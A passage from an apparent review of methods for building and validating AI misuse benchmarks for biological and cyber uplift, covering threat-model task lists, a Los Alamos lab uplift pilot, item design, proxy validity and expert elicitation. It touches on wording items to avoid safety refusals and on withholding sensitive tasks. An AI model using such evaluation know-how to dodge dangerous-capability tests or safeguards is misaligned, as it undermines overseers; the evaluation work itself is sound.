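Biological attacks are rare, so benchmark developers have relied more on experts. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) divided a hypothetical attack using bacteria into nine categories and 27 smaller elements. Ten biosecurity experts helped with this division, then listed 117 tasks that an attacker might need to complete. They marked each task as essential or merely helpful, and noted whether it applied to every attack or only to certain routes. The second distinction matters because a step that seems critical may not stop an attacker who can find a way around it.

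Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology wrote questions that an attacker might ask while working on each task. The researchers included non-experts to imitate attackers with limited knowledge. The two groups wrote 2,991 questions, which the researchers reduced to 1,361 by removing, among others, duplicates, questions that were easy to answer without AI, and questions about terrorism in general.

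*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes the next step, building the benchmark. The team gathered over 7,000 candidate items from online contributors, red-teaming and existing benchmarks. They kept 1,010 after removing duplicates, assessing whether each item could reveal uplift, and checking quality.

Grouping items by task can reveal a dangerous capability that a total score would hide. Ackerman and colleagues imagine a model that fails 75% of the questions, but whose correct answers give fairly complete instructions for one task. Its total score of 25% would look reassuring, while its score on that task would show the danger. Grouping also helps when ten questions depend on the same piece of knowledge, since otherwise a model that learns it will appear to have made ten separate improvements.

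The number of questions about a task does not measure its importance. Acquisition and production account for 547 of the 1,361 questions, or 40%, partly because the experts listed more tasks in those categories. A simple average would give them the most weight whether or not they are the hardest parts for an attacker.

Ackerman and colleagues planned to test candidate items with ordinary search tools and keep those that were hard to answer that way. This is sensible, but the result depends on who searches. A researcher who knows the right terms might quickly find an answer that a novice would never find. The test could therefore remove the questions on which AI would help a novice most. The control group in a trial shows what novices can find.

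*BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) criticises the framework for focusing on tasks without an explicit way to rate how serious the assistance is, and for not modelling misuse as a life cycle. The second criticism seems only partly fair, because the nine categories run from choosing a weapon to carrying out the attack. A more basic problem, which Ackerman and colleagues raise themselves, is that as far as they know, nobody involved had ever planned a biological attack.

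Other benchmarks cover only part of a chain. The three tasks in *ABC-Bench* correspond to steps towards obtaining a hazardous DNA sequence. Its developers recommend that benchmarks cover a whole route to harm, but say that theirs does not yet. Partial coverage makes it difficult to draw conclusions about the whole route, because a model could do well on every tested step and still fail to help with an untested one. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* also supports deriving benchmarks from the structure of a task.

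*DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) derived eight categories of risk from policy documents, including the Biological Weapons Convention and the EU AI Act. It kept a scenario only if existing laboratory data provided a numerical answer to score against. This rule makes the scoring more objective, but it would exclude a critical step that nobody had measured.

None of these benchmarks began with observations of people attempting the work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* started from existing benchmarks and gave their questions to novices. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored about 28% with AI and 5% without it. This shows that AI helped novices answer the questions, but not that the questions cover what would stop a novice in a laboratory.

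### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* proposes deriving the benchmark from what people do. It reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned five of them to use the internet alone and five to use the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1. They encouraged the AI group to use ChatGPT's "deep research" mode, which searches the web and writes a detailed answer.

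Participants had to insert DNA into *E. coli* bacteria to make them produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. They worked separately, with the necessary materials and equipment, while observers watched. The task took three days, and each day's work depended on success the day before. On day one they put the DNA into the bacteria and left them to grow overnight. On day two they moved a colony into liquid, grew it to the right density and added a chemical that starts protein production. On day three they grew the bacteria further and collected them for testing.

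| First attempt | Internet only | Internet and AI | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day one | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.25 |
| Day two | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 2.4 |
| Day three | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| All three days | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 |

Anyone who failed could try again. According to the paper's text, one more person in the control group finished on the second attempt, but its table shows two. The table is probably correct, because it matches the text's total of three finishers out of five. In the AI group, one of the two people who had failed succeeded on the second attempt, making four out of five. The second attempt therefore reduced the difference between the groups from two people to one.

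The researchers then tested the samples for proinsulin and detected it in those from two of the three finishers in the control group and three of the four in the AI group. The other finisher in each group had still passed the daily checks, which relied mainly on whether the bacteria grew. A benchmark item based on these checks could reward advice that keeps bacteria alive but does not get them to make the protein.

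The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, for example by suggesting how to write another prompt. This let the researchers see more of each person's work, but it makes the success rates a poor guide to what people could do alone. Some participants said the length of o1's answers slowed their work.

### Finding where uplift occurs

The pilot's first attempts show how step-level results can locate uplift. Conditional success is the success rate among people who reached a step. A group's overall success rate is the product of its conditional rates:

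- Internet only: 4/5 × 1/4 × 1/1 = 1/5
- Internet and AI: 5/5 × 3/5 × 3/3 = 3/5

The overall uplift ratio of 3 is likewise the product of the daily ratios, 1.25 × 2.4 × 1. These calculations don't require success on different days to be independent, because each rate counts only the people who reached that day. Most of the apparent uplift came from day two, which was also the biggest obstacle. Five of the nine people who reached it failed, compared with one failure on day one and none on day three. Day two is therefore the best candidate source of benchmark items.

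The evidence for uplift on day two is very weak. A one-sided Fisher exact test, which suits small groups, gives a P value of about 0.36. Because one of the four people in the control group passed, all five in the AI group would have had to pass for the P value to fall below 0.05. If the true success rates were 25% and 60%, roughly 30 people in each group would have to reach day two for a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

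The Los Alamos researchers argue that people and circumstances vary too much for uplift studies to rely on statistical significance, so they would rather collect detailed records of how people use AI and what goes wrong. As a rough guide, they suggest setting the number of people in the AI group to 1 divided by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failure. A 1% probability would require about 100 people. A group of that size would have only a 63% chance of including at least one example of something that happens to 1% of users.

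One transcript is enough to show that a model gave a novice a wrong instruction. But the claim that AI helped more on day two than on day one is a comparison, so it needs data from enough people. Otherwise a chance result in one small trial could determine what evaluators test in every later model.

The researchers recommend running one or more large trials, possibly through a consortium, to find "exactly where and how uplift is occurring". Evaluators would then recreate the situations where uplift occurred in text, audio and video and present them to each new model. A search of preprints since mid-2025 found no benchmark built this way from a completed trial, though developers may have unpublished ones.

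### Which steps should become items?

A benchmark for future models also needs items about steps where AI has not yet helped. Trial results suggest different uses for each step.

| Most people without AI | Most people with AI | Use in a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Few items, because the step is not a barrier |
| Fail | Pass | Items that show whether other models provide the same help |
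| Fail | Fail | Items that could give early warning if a newer model removes the barrier |
| Pass | Fail | Items that show whether newer models still mislead people |

In the Active Site trial, most people in both groups failed at molecular cloning. If evaluators wrote items only about the steps where AI had already helped, they could miss a new model that solved the cloning problem. Some barriers will still need physical tests, because a model can give perfect instructions to someone who cannot carry them out.

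A trial can't identify every critical capability. If nobody reaches a step, there is no behaviour to observe, so experts still have to write the items for that step. A trial where each person does a task once also cannot show whether AI would let an attacker repeat it against thousands of targets. Evaluators therefore need the threat model to choose the trial's tasks and fill these gaps, and they need the trial to check which tasks stop people.

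### Turning a failure into an item

Evaluators first need a workflow divided into parts they can score separately. Two benchmarks for ordinary biological research show how to do this. *BixBench3* (2026) divides published studies into connected analyses and scores each output against the published result, with 138 outputs across 20 tasks. *OmicsBench* (2026) similarly divides its 97 tasks into subtasks, typically seven each. The longest chain of dependent subtasks in a task is usually three, so an early mistake does not necessarily spoil all the later work.

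The table gives a possible procedure for building items from a trial. A step whose basis is inference follows from the sources discussed here, but none of them describes it in full.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Split the workflow into segments | Published practice in *BixBench3* and *OmicsBench* |
| Compare conditional success | Inference, using the Los Alamos data |
| Classify errors from transcripts | Los Alamos recommends recording types of mistake; the categories below are inference |
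| Recreate the user's situation | Inference from the Los Alamos proposal to simulate points of uplift |
| Write the item and scoring rule | General guidance from Gekker and colleagues; basing it on a trial is inference |
| Replace hazardous content | Published practice |
| Hold items back | Published practice |

After finding a segment where people often fail, evaluators need to know why. They could classify each failure by whether the person lacked a fact, misread the state of the experiment, followed wrong advice, ignored correct advice or made a physical mistake. Two people should classify the same transcripts separately, then compare their decisions. The Los Alamos researchers also recommend using several independent observers, who should record what participants do and avoid guessing what they think.

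The categories help decide what kind of item to write. If a model gave wrong advice, the item can test whether a newer model gives the right answer. If people ignored correct advice, a more accurate answer may not help, and the item should test whether the model explains itself clearly. An item based on a physical mistake might need a video, or the mistake might be unsuitable for an automated benchmark. Failures in the control group are also useful, because participants' searches and observers' notes show what people might have asked a model.

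The item should then recreate the person's situation when things went wrong. It might include the earlier conversation, a photograph, the available materials and any mistake the person had not noticed. Replacing these details with an expert's tidy summary would remove some of the difficulty.

Starting an item at the moment of failure has a disadvantage, because the earlier conversation contains an older model's advice and a newer model might have prevented the mistake several messages before. Evaluators could write two versions, one starting at the beginning of the segment and the other where the person got stuck. The first tests whether a model can prevent the mistake, and the second tests whether it can help someone recover from it.

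The Los Alamos researchers did not publish the causes of the day-two failures, so the following example is invented. A novice reports that the liquid has become slightly cloudy and asks whether to add the chemical that starts protein production. A photograph of the measuring instrument shows that the bacteria have not reached the required density. A useful answer would read the display correctly, tell the novice to wait and explain when to measure again. An answer that said to add the chemical immediately would fail, even if it explained the general procedure well.

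Gekker and colleagues recommend several checkpoints within a task, so that the result shows more than success or failure. In this example, reading the display and giving the right instruction could count separately. Evaluators should also try the item on the model that participants used in the trial. If the model never repeats the mistake found in the transcripts, the item is probably missing something important.

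A benchmark item should let the model respond to new information, because an item that allows only one answer might underestimate what a user could achieve over several attempts. In the laboratory-robot experiments in *ABC-Bench*, the model assembled DNA successfully all three times with the real robot, but did worse in a simulator. The developers think this was because a person ran each script on the real robot and passed error messages back to the model until the script worked, whereas in the simulator the model did not always check its own work.

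Items from a trial should be relatively safe, because the trial uses a proxy task. Items from a threat model may need more changes. Evaluators can replace a dangerous organism or DNA sequence with a harmless one, but the replacement must preserve whatever made the step difficult. When measuring ability, they should also avoid wording that triggers safety refusals. *ABC-Bench* disguised the purpose of its most sensitive task, but three of the eight models still refused every version.

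A list of individually harmless items can be dangerous if it reveals the order of steps in an attack. Ackerman and colleagues published their general categories but restricted the ordered list of 117 tasks to vetted users. *ABC-Bench* withholds the prompt for its most sensitive task.

Withholding items also stops models from learning the answers during training. *OmicsBench* keeps 94 of its 97 tasks private. Rewriting a public item may not be enough. Gekker and colleagues suggest that a rewritten item is different enough if recognising the original would be harder than solving the new version, but admit this is difficult to check. Items based on a trial carry an extra risk because participants may have typed the same questions into commercial systems whose developers store conversations.

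### Who reaches the later steps?

The success rate among people who reach a step can mislead if AI changes who gets that far, as with virus production in the Active Site trial. In this invented example, each group has 50 skilled and 50 less skilled people. AI helps less skilled people pass step one and raises everyone's chance of passing step two by ten percentage points.

| | Without AI | With AI |
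|---|---|---|
| Skilled people who pass step one | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Less skilled people who pass step one | 10 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Skilled people who then pass step two | 24 of 40 (60%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Less skilled people who then pass step two | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Everyone who then passes step two | 26 of 50 (52%) | 37 of 70 (53%) |

The conditional success rates for step two are almost identical, at 52% and 53%, even though AI helped everyone who reached it. This is because more of the people who reached step two in the AI group were less skilled. An evaluator who looked only at conditional success might decide that step two didn't need any items.

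Selection also affects the questions in the transcripts. People who reach a late step are likely to be more capable than those who drop out, so they may describe their problems better. Items based on their conversations could make a model seem more helpful to novices than it is.

The Los Alamos researchers recommend designing tasks so that people can attempt each segment even if they failed the previous one. In their pilot, this would have meant giving correctly prepared bacteria on day two to participants who failed on day one. This design would provide data on every segment, and recording who needed help would preserve some evidence about the whole workflow.

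This solves most of the problem, but people who succeeded earlier may still have gained useful practice. A stricter design would randomly assign AI access again at the start of each segment. The groups would then be comparable in every segment, although people who had used AI earlier might remember what they had learned. Evaluators could use this design to choose items and run a separate trial of the uninterrupted workflow to measure overall uplift.

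### When the bottleneck moves

The bottleneck changed while the Los Alamos researchers were developing their pilot. They first tried a version of ChatGPT that handled video, audio and text. Its instructions to volunteers often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The problem seemed to disappear when the researchers switched to o1 with deep research. A benchmark built around this error might have shown the improvement, but it would soon have stopped distinguishing between models.

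Removing one bottleneck can expose another. If a newer model helped everyone through day two of the pilot, getting the bacteria to make the protein might become the main difficulty, since two of the seven people who finished produced no detectable proinsulin. Scores on a benchmark containing only day-two items would then be excellent even if users still often failed.

Ackerman and colleagues asked experts to choose tasks that would still be necessary in five years, which is reasonable because attackers' basic requirements change more slowly than AI models do. But the tasks that stop people may change within months. Evaluators can therefore keep the same list of segments while replacing individual items and adjusting how much attention they give each segment.

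Rodriguez and colleagues plan to keep updating their attack types, bottlenecks and measurements. Doing the same for a benchmark based on a trial would mean observing new users regularly, especially after a major change such as the move from chatbots to agents. These studies could be smaller than the original trial if they were only meant to find new kinds of failure. Measuring whether uplift had moved from one segment to another would again require enough people to compare the groups.

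## Do benchmark scores predict what people can do with a model?

A benchmark item can come from a critical step and still poorly predict what people achieve with a model. Evaluators therefore also need evidence of predictive validity, which for a misuse benchmark is how well scores predict uplift on a harmful task. Nobody can safely measure uplift on the most harmful tasks, so the case for a benchmark has to combine argument with data from safer tasks.

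### Necessary and correlated proxies

Developers often argue that a model cannot give dangerous help because it fails a benchmark of proxy tasks. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Declare and Justify* that this argument holds only if success on the proxy tasks is necessary for success on the dangerous task. They want regulators to make developers state this assumption and justify it to outside experts.

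A correlated proxy supports the weaker claim that models that do well on it are more likely to be dangerous, but a dangerous model may still fail it. In this invented example, an evaluator already knows that 20 out of 100 models can give dangerous help, and tests all of them on two proxy tasks.

| | Necessary proxy | Correlated proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
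| Harmless models that pass | 30 of 80 | 14 of 80 |
| Dangerous models among those that fail | 0 of 50 | 4 of 70 |
| Correlation between passing and being dangerous | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The correlated proxy has the higher correlation, yet about 6% of the models that fail it are dangerous. Correlation reflects both dangerous models that fail and harmless models that pass, while an argument that a model is safe depends only on how often dangerous models fail. Of the 50 models that pass the necessary proxy, 30 are harmless, so a pass is a reason to investigate further but does not prove danger.

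A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) give a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to add unacceptable cyber risk. They define proxy tasks as tasks on which performance is correlated with the dangerous capability. However, they call the tasks adequate only if failing them implies that the threat is of no concern, an implication that correlation alone cannot support.

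Under their template, a developer can defend the choice of tasks by showing either that the tasks resemble necessary steps of the attack or that performance on them strongly predicts success for some other reason. If the developer relies on prediction, some dangerous models may still fail the tasks, and the safety case should estimate how many.

The pass mark matters as well as the task. In the template's example, the attacker is a technical person without security expertise who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". To find the score that matches this level, evaluators would need to test non-experts and apprentices who have only internet search. If they set the pass mark too high, a model could fail the benchmark and still give a non-expert all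 the help the attack requires.

Goemans and colleagues prefer to set the pass mark by experiment, but warn that participants may have different motives and constraints from real attackers. They also acknowledge that a lack of reliable data on human uplift makes this kind of safety case less credible. Commercial pressure could also lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly on, so Goemans and colleagues recommend that outsiders check the selection.

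### Ways around a proxy

A proxy stops being necessary if there is another way to cause the harm. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could sometimes rule this out for misuse, but only if they understand the possible routes as well as the attackers do. This is a high standard when the attacker might be a government. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to meet it for AI systems that act autonomously, because such a system might use methods no human would think of.

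A proxy may also understate what an attacker can do if the attacker uses the model differently from the evaluator. Goemans and colleagues point out that someone with technical skills could build an agent that is more capable than the same model in a chat window. They therefore want evaluators to run automated tests of agents in addition to studies of people using a chatbot.

Attackers can also combine models. Participants in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* could put the same problem to several leading models and compare the answers. Suppose a task has several necessary steps, and one model fails only at the second while another fails only at the fourth. Both models would seem safe if evaluated separately, but a person with access to both could complete the task.

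The person may supply an ability that the model lacks. If a model cannot interpret a failed experiment, that may stop a novice but not a trained biologist. Either the person or the model must have the ability, so the model's failure is reassuring only if the person in the threat model lacks it too.

Using benchmarks for early warning requires further assumptions. Evaluators test for precursor capabilities, which they expect to appear before dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart note that the precursor must be necessary for the dangerous capability, and must appear early enough for evaluators to notice it before the dangerous capability emerges. They did not think developers could rigorously justify either assumption in 2024.

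### Benchmark scores with and without a user

A direct test of whether benchmark scores predict uplift would measure the uplift from several models on the same task and compare it with their scores. In cybersecurity, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that there are no objectively verifiable data linking benchmark scores to uplift in the factors that determine risk.

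The closest comparison is *ChatBench*, in which Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) used 396 ordinary exam questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. They asked a strong model, GPT-4o, and a weaker one, Llama 3.1 8B, each question 50 times. They also recruited 650 people online, who answered some questions alone and others while chatting with one of the models.

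The two models' accuracy differed by an average of 25 percentage points when they worked alone and answered freely. The difference shrank to nine points among people who used the chatbot immediately, and to five among people who first tried the question themselves. The model that scored higher on the benchmark was also more useful to people, but its lead on the benchmark was roughly three to five times its lead in practice.

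The conversations suggested two reasons. People introduced ambiguity, whereas the benchmark gave the model the full question and all the possible answers. People also sometimes noticed mistakes in the model's reasoning, and the weaker model made more for them to catch.

The benchmark was also bad at predicting which questions AI would help with. Across questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy on its own and people's improvement with AI was only 0.26 or 0.27, depending on whether people tried the question before using AI. That correlation accounts for about 7% of the variation. Random error from limited data on each question explains some of the weakness, but probably not most of it. The correlation with people's total accuracy with AI was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculated that it would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if people with AI had been as accurate as the model.

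Taking people's unaided accuracy into account raised the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy with AI to between 0.55 and 0.63, which still left at least 60% of the variation unexplained. The gap between the model's accuracy and that of people using it also depended on how the model had to answer. The gap averaged 21 points when researchers required a single letter, as many benchmarks do, and ten points when they let the model answer freely.

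These results come from exam questions and models released in 2024, so we cannot infer from them how large the gap would be for a cyberattack or an experiment. Comparing two models also cannot show whether uplift rises steadily with benchmark scores, because a straight line fits any two points.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* is closer to misuse because it covered eight sets of biology tasks. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so here too the benchmark scores overstated what people achieved. But the novices could use several models at once, so the study cannot separate the uplift from each model. After the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues likewise concluded that strong benchmark results may overstate AI's effect on physical laboratory work.

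### Comparing tasks by their features

If researchers cannot test people on the harmful task, they might validate a proxy on safer tasks that resemble it. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to measure the resemblance. They describe each task with 18 numbers, which experts would assign:

- four for cognitive demands, such as complexity and expertise
- six for fields of knowledge, such as programming, chemistry and biology
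- four for resources, such as tools and materials
- four for risk, such as how easy the activity is to detect or reverse

Each feature also has a weight for its importance in a given field. For two tasks with features *a*₁ to *a*₁₈ and *b*₁ to *b*₁₈, and weights *w*₁ to *w*₁₈, the similarity score is:

*S* = Σ *w*ₖ*a*ₖ*b*ₖ / (|Σ *w*ₖ*a*ₖ| × |Σ *w*ₖ*b*ₖ|)

The numerator is large when both tasks have high values for the same important features. The denominator is supposed to adjust for the overall size of the numbers.

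To find out what a similarity score means in practice, researchers would collect many pairs of proxy and target tasks, measure uplift on both tasks in each pair and calculate the correlation. They would then estimate how the probability that a proxy is valid depends on its similarity to the target, using a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that always stays between 0 and 1:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*β*₀ + *β*₁*S*))

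Here *β*₀ sets the probability at zero similarity, and *β*₁ controls how quickly the probability rises with *S*. If the relationship held, an evaluator could estimate, before running a trial, how likely a new proxy is to be valid. Publishing the features and scores would also let different teams compare their proxies.

This proposal is attractive because it makes a vague claim of resemblance testable. Its main difficulty is that researchers can measure uplift only on targets safe enough to give to participants, so applying the result to a dangerous target still assumes that the same relationship holds there.

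### Checking the biosecurity example

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the method with a biosecurity example. The proxy task is to design a protocol for making a harmless protein from mail-order materials, and the target task is to write a plan for acquiring biological materials that could have harmful uses. They report a similarity of 0.78 and a probability of 0.88 that the proxy is valid. They say they chose the parameters for illustration and that the details need empirical testing, so neither number is evidence about a real proxy.

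The last step of the calculation is correct. With the paper's values of 0.75 for *β*₀ and 1.59 for *β*₁, a similarity of 0.78 gives a probability of 88%. But these values would also give two tasks with no similarity a 68% chance of being a valid pair, and a similarity of 1 would raise this only to 91%. Real data would have to produce a much steeper curve for the similarity score to be useful.

Readers cannot reproduce the similarity of 0.78 because the paper does not list the biosecurity weights it mentions. The formula also has a more basic problem, which is visible when every feature has the same weight.

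| Calculation | Proxy compared with target | Proxy compared with itself |
|---|---|---|
| Printed formula, weights that add up to 1 | 1.08 | 1.22 |
| Printed formula, every weight set to 1 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Ordinary cosine similarity | 0.90 | 1.00 |

A similarity score should be 1 when a task is compared with itself, but the printed formula gives 1.22 or 0.07 depending on the scale of the weights. Doubling every weight halves the score, even though the features keep the same relative importance. The intended formula was probably a weighted cosine similarity, which has a different denominator:

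*S* = Σ *w*ₖ*a*ₖ*b*ₖ / √(Σ *w*ₖ*a*ₖ² × Σ *w*ₖ*b*ₖ²)

This always gives 1 for identical tasks, and rescaling the weights has no effect. It would still be a questionable choice, because it compares the pattern of the features and ignores their size. A task with every feature at 0.3 would count as identical to one with every feature at 0.9, although the second might be far more difficult. A measure based on the distance between the values would avoid this.

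The choice of features also affects the similarity score. In the example, the proxy and target have a cosine similarity of 0.99 across the 14 features covering cognitive demands, knowledge and resources, but only 0.65 across the four risk features. A safe proxy has to differ from a dangerous task in risk, and there is little reason to expect that difference to change how much AI helps. Including the risk features could therefore penalise a proxy for being safe. None of the 18 features directly represents manual skill, which matters a great deal in laboratory work.

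The validation procedure also has a gap. The logistic function is supposed to give the probability that a particular pair of tasks reaches a minimum correlation. But one trial of each task produces one uplift figure for the proxy and one for the target, and a correlation cannot be calculated from a single pair of figures. Researchers could solve this by testing several models on both tasks and checking whether those that give more uplift on the proxy also give more on the target. They could also group task pairs with similar *S* values and calculate a correlation for each group.

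The paper is inconsistent about how strong the relationship has to be. Its main text suggests an *R*² above 0.25, meaning that the proxy predicts more than a quarter of the variation in results that the researchers did not use to fit the statistical model. Its appendix recommends a correlation of at least 0.25, which in a simple linear relationship corresponds to an *R*² of only about 0.06.

Even the stricter standard is too weak for deciding that a model is safe. Suppose uplift on both tasks follows a normal distribution, and a model gives below-average uplift on the proxy. If the correlation is 0.25, the model still has a 42% chance of giving above-average uplift on the target, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. If the correlation is 0.5, the chance is 33%.

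A high correlation between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target would not be enough either. If uplift on the target were always three times as large, the correlation would be perfect, but an evaluator who used the proxy's figure directly would greatly underestimate the danger. Researchers need to check whether the proxy predicts the size of the uplift as well as the ranking.

Collecting enough data would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true correlation of 0.25 from zero, researchers would need about 120 independent pairs of tasks, with a human trial for both tasks in each pair. For a correlation of 0.5, they would need about 29 pairs.

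### Predicting uplift with a regression

Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores, using data from earlier human trials. The prediction would take the form of a regression:

*U* ~ *β*₁*BM*₁ + *β*₂*BM*₂ + … + *β*ₙ*BM*ₙ

*U* is the uplift ratio and each *BM* is a benchmark score. Each coefficient *β* is the expected change in *U* when its score rises by one unit and the others stay the same. A developer could then estimate uplift for a minor new version of a model within hours. It would run human trials as spot checks, or as follow-ups when the predicted uplift exceeded a set threshold.

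Different harms would need different benchmarks. For biology, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest combining tests of instruction-following with graduate-level biology exams. For cybersecurity, they suggest tests of general programming and of the ability to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a security weakness). This approach would reward developers for making benchmarks that predict uplift well, rather than ones that are merely hard.

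The equation as printed has no constant term, which statistical shorthand often omits. Without a constant, a model that scored zero on every benchmark would have a predicted uplift ratio of 0, meaning that access to it would stop everyone from succeeding. A useless model should have a ratio of about 1. Adding a constant or predicting the logarithm of the ratio would fix this.

The regression also has to leave out any trial where nobody in the control group succeeded, even though such a trial may be the most worrying, because its uplift ratio would require dividing by zero. Researchers could instead model the number of successes in each group, which works even if one of the numbers is zero.

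The lack of data is a harder problem. Vaccaro and colleagues' review of published evaluations contains only nine numerical uplift ratios, from five sources that used different tasks and participants. Even if researchers had consistent results for five models and found a correlation of 0.8 between benchmark scores and uplift, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.28 to 0.99, a range that includes a weak negative relationship and a nearly perfect positive one.

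Using several benchmarks makes this worse, because each one adds a coefficient to estimate. Newer models also tend to improve on many benchmarks at once, so the data might show that uplift rises with general ability without showing which benchmark accounts for the increase. That would be acceptable if future models kept improving in the same way, but not if a developer trained one to be unusually good at a single dangerous skill.

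A regression is most reliable for models similar to those in its data, but evaluators most need predictions for more capable models. The way people use models can also change. A regression based on chatbot trials includes no data on agents, and RAND's later test suggests that agents can remove obstacles that stopped chatbot users.

If developers run trials with people only when the regression predicts high uplift, they will find false alarms but will rarely find a dangerous model with a low prediction. They should therefore run some of the spot checks on randomly chosen models with low predictions.

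### Asking experts what a score means

Murray and colleagues use expert judgement where data are missing. Their study, led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI, estimates the annual damage from nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. For each kind, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes.

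They start from a baseline without useful AI and ask how these factors would change if attackers had a model with a given benchmark result. The benchmarks are Cybench, a set of 40 security competition tasks, and BountyBench, which has 40 real vulnerabilities that a model must detect, exploit or repair.

*ChatBench* measured how people performed with a model, whereas *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* asks experts to estimate what people could do with one. An evaluator picks about five tasks of increasing difficulty from a benchmark. Experts suppose that a particular task is the hardest one a model can solve reliably, meaning more than nine times out of ten, and they may infer what else such a model could do. They then estimate a probability or quantity, such as how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain type of malware with the model's help.

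Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value falls within that range. The experts discuss their answers, then revise them separately. A computer repeatedly draws values from the resulting ranges and multiplies them to produce a distribution of possible damage.

Collecting expert estimates takes a lot of work. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small business, and each person had to give up to 50 estimates per round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different experts.

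On the ransomware scenario, the model's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as large as the model's. Agreement on probabilities is therefore a weak reason to trust the model's estimates of total damage in the other scenarios.

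The human experts also disagreed with one another, especially about what the hardest tasks implied for quantities. One treated the score as uninformative about the risk factor, giving the same estimates whichever benchmark task the model could solve. Another gave a value a third of the estimate without AI, perhaps because they overlooked that estimate.

According to the models, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was in phishing by amateurs. But phishing depends on deceiving people, and neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests social engineering. Claude explained its estimate by citing AI's ability to write personalised emails and gather information about targets, which it could have known about without either score. The estimate may be reasonable, but it provides little evidence about whether these benchmarks predict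 how much AI helps with phishing.

Two scenarios, including espionage by governments, showed a fall in risk. Murray and colleagues think this was partly because Claude gave narrower ranges than the estimates without AI had. When the original range had a long tail of very high values, narrowing it lowered the average even if AI had no effect on attackers. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

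When tasks are ranked by difficulty, experts also assume that a model that can solve one task can solve every easier one, but real models do not always do so. Cybench ranks tasks by how long the fastest human team took to solve them, which is only a rough guide to their difficulty for an attacker or a model. The scale ends at the hardest task, so models that can solve every task receive the same estimate, even if some are much more dangerous.

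Expert judgement has advantages over the other methods. Experts can make provisional estimates about a government's best hackers, whom researchers cannot recruit for an uplift trial, and about models that do not exist yet. Publishing these estimates lets others see exactly where they disagree. The nuclear industry has long used expert estimates for rare accidents. But most of the specialists and forecasters who predicted the Active Site result overestimated uplift, so expert agreement is not enough to validate a benchmark.

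### What would validate each method?

These methods rely on different assumptions, so they need different evidence.

| Method | Main assumption | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary proxy | Nobody can cause the harm without the tested ability | Searches for other routes, and trials that look for people who succeed with a model that fails the proxy |
| Task similarity | AI gives similar uplift on tasks with similar features | Uplift from several models on many pairs of tasks |
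| Regression on benchmark scores | The relationship in past trials holds for new models and users | Predictions for models left out of the regression |
| Expert elicitation | Experts can judge what a benchmark result means for an attack | Forecasts made before trials, and later data on attacks |

SaferAI has run some checks on its expert method. In one, the researchers secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was reviewing, and the expert objected to all three. In others, language models' estimates usually changed in the expected direction when the researchers described a stronger attacker or better defences. These checks can reveal implausible or inconsistent numbers, but an estimate can pass them and still be wrong.

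Data on real attacks would be a stronger test. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and damage does not visibly rise, that counts strongly against the model. However, the cyber risk models do not include defenders' responses to AI. Damage could stay level because defenders improved, even if the experts were right about how much AI helped attackers.

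Uplift trials can test the link between benchmark scores and assistance more directly. Researchers could give one group only internet access and give each of several other groups a different model, ranging from weak to strong. They would record the models' benchmark scores and collect expert forecasts before seeing the results. With a shared control group and 100 people in each group, a trial of five models would need 600 people, compared with 1,000 for five separate trials.

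Five models would still be too few to estimate precisely how scores relate to uplift. Researchers could get more information by comparing the two for each step of the task. Five models and ten steps would provide 50 comparisons, but these would not be independent, because a model that helps with one step is likely to help with others.

The researchers could fit the regression to the four older models and use it to predict uplift from the newest, as a developer would in practice. They should look especially for a model with low benchmark scores and high uplift. Even one clear case would show that a low score does not rule out dangerous help.

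## How is the difficulty of a task measured?

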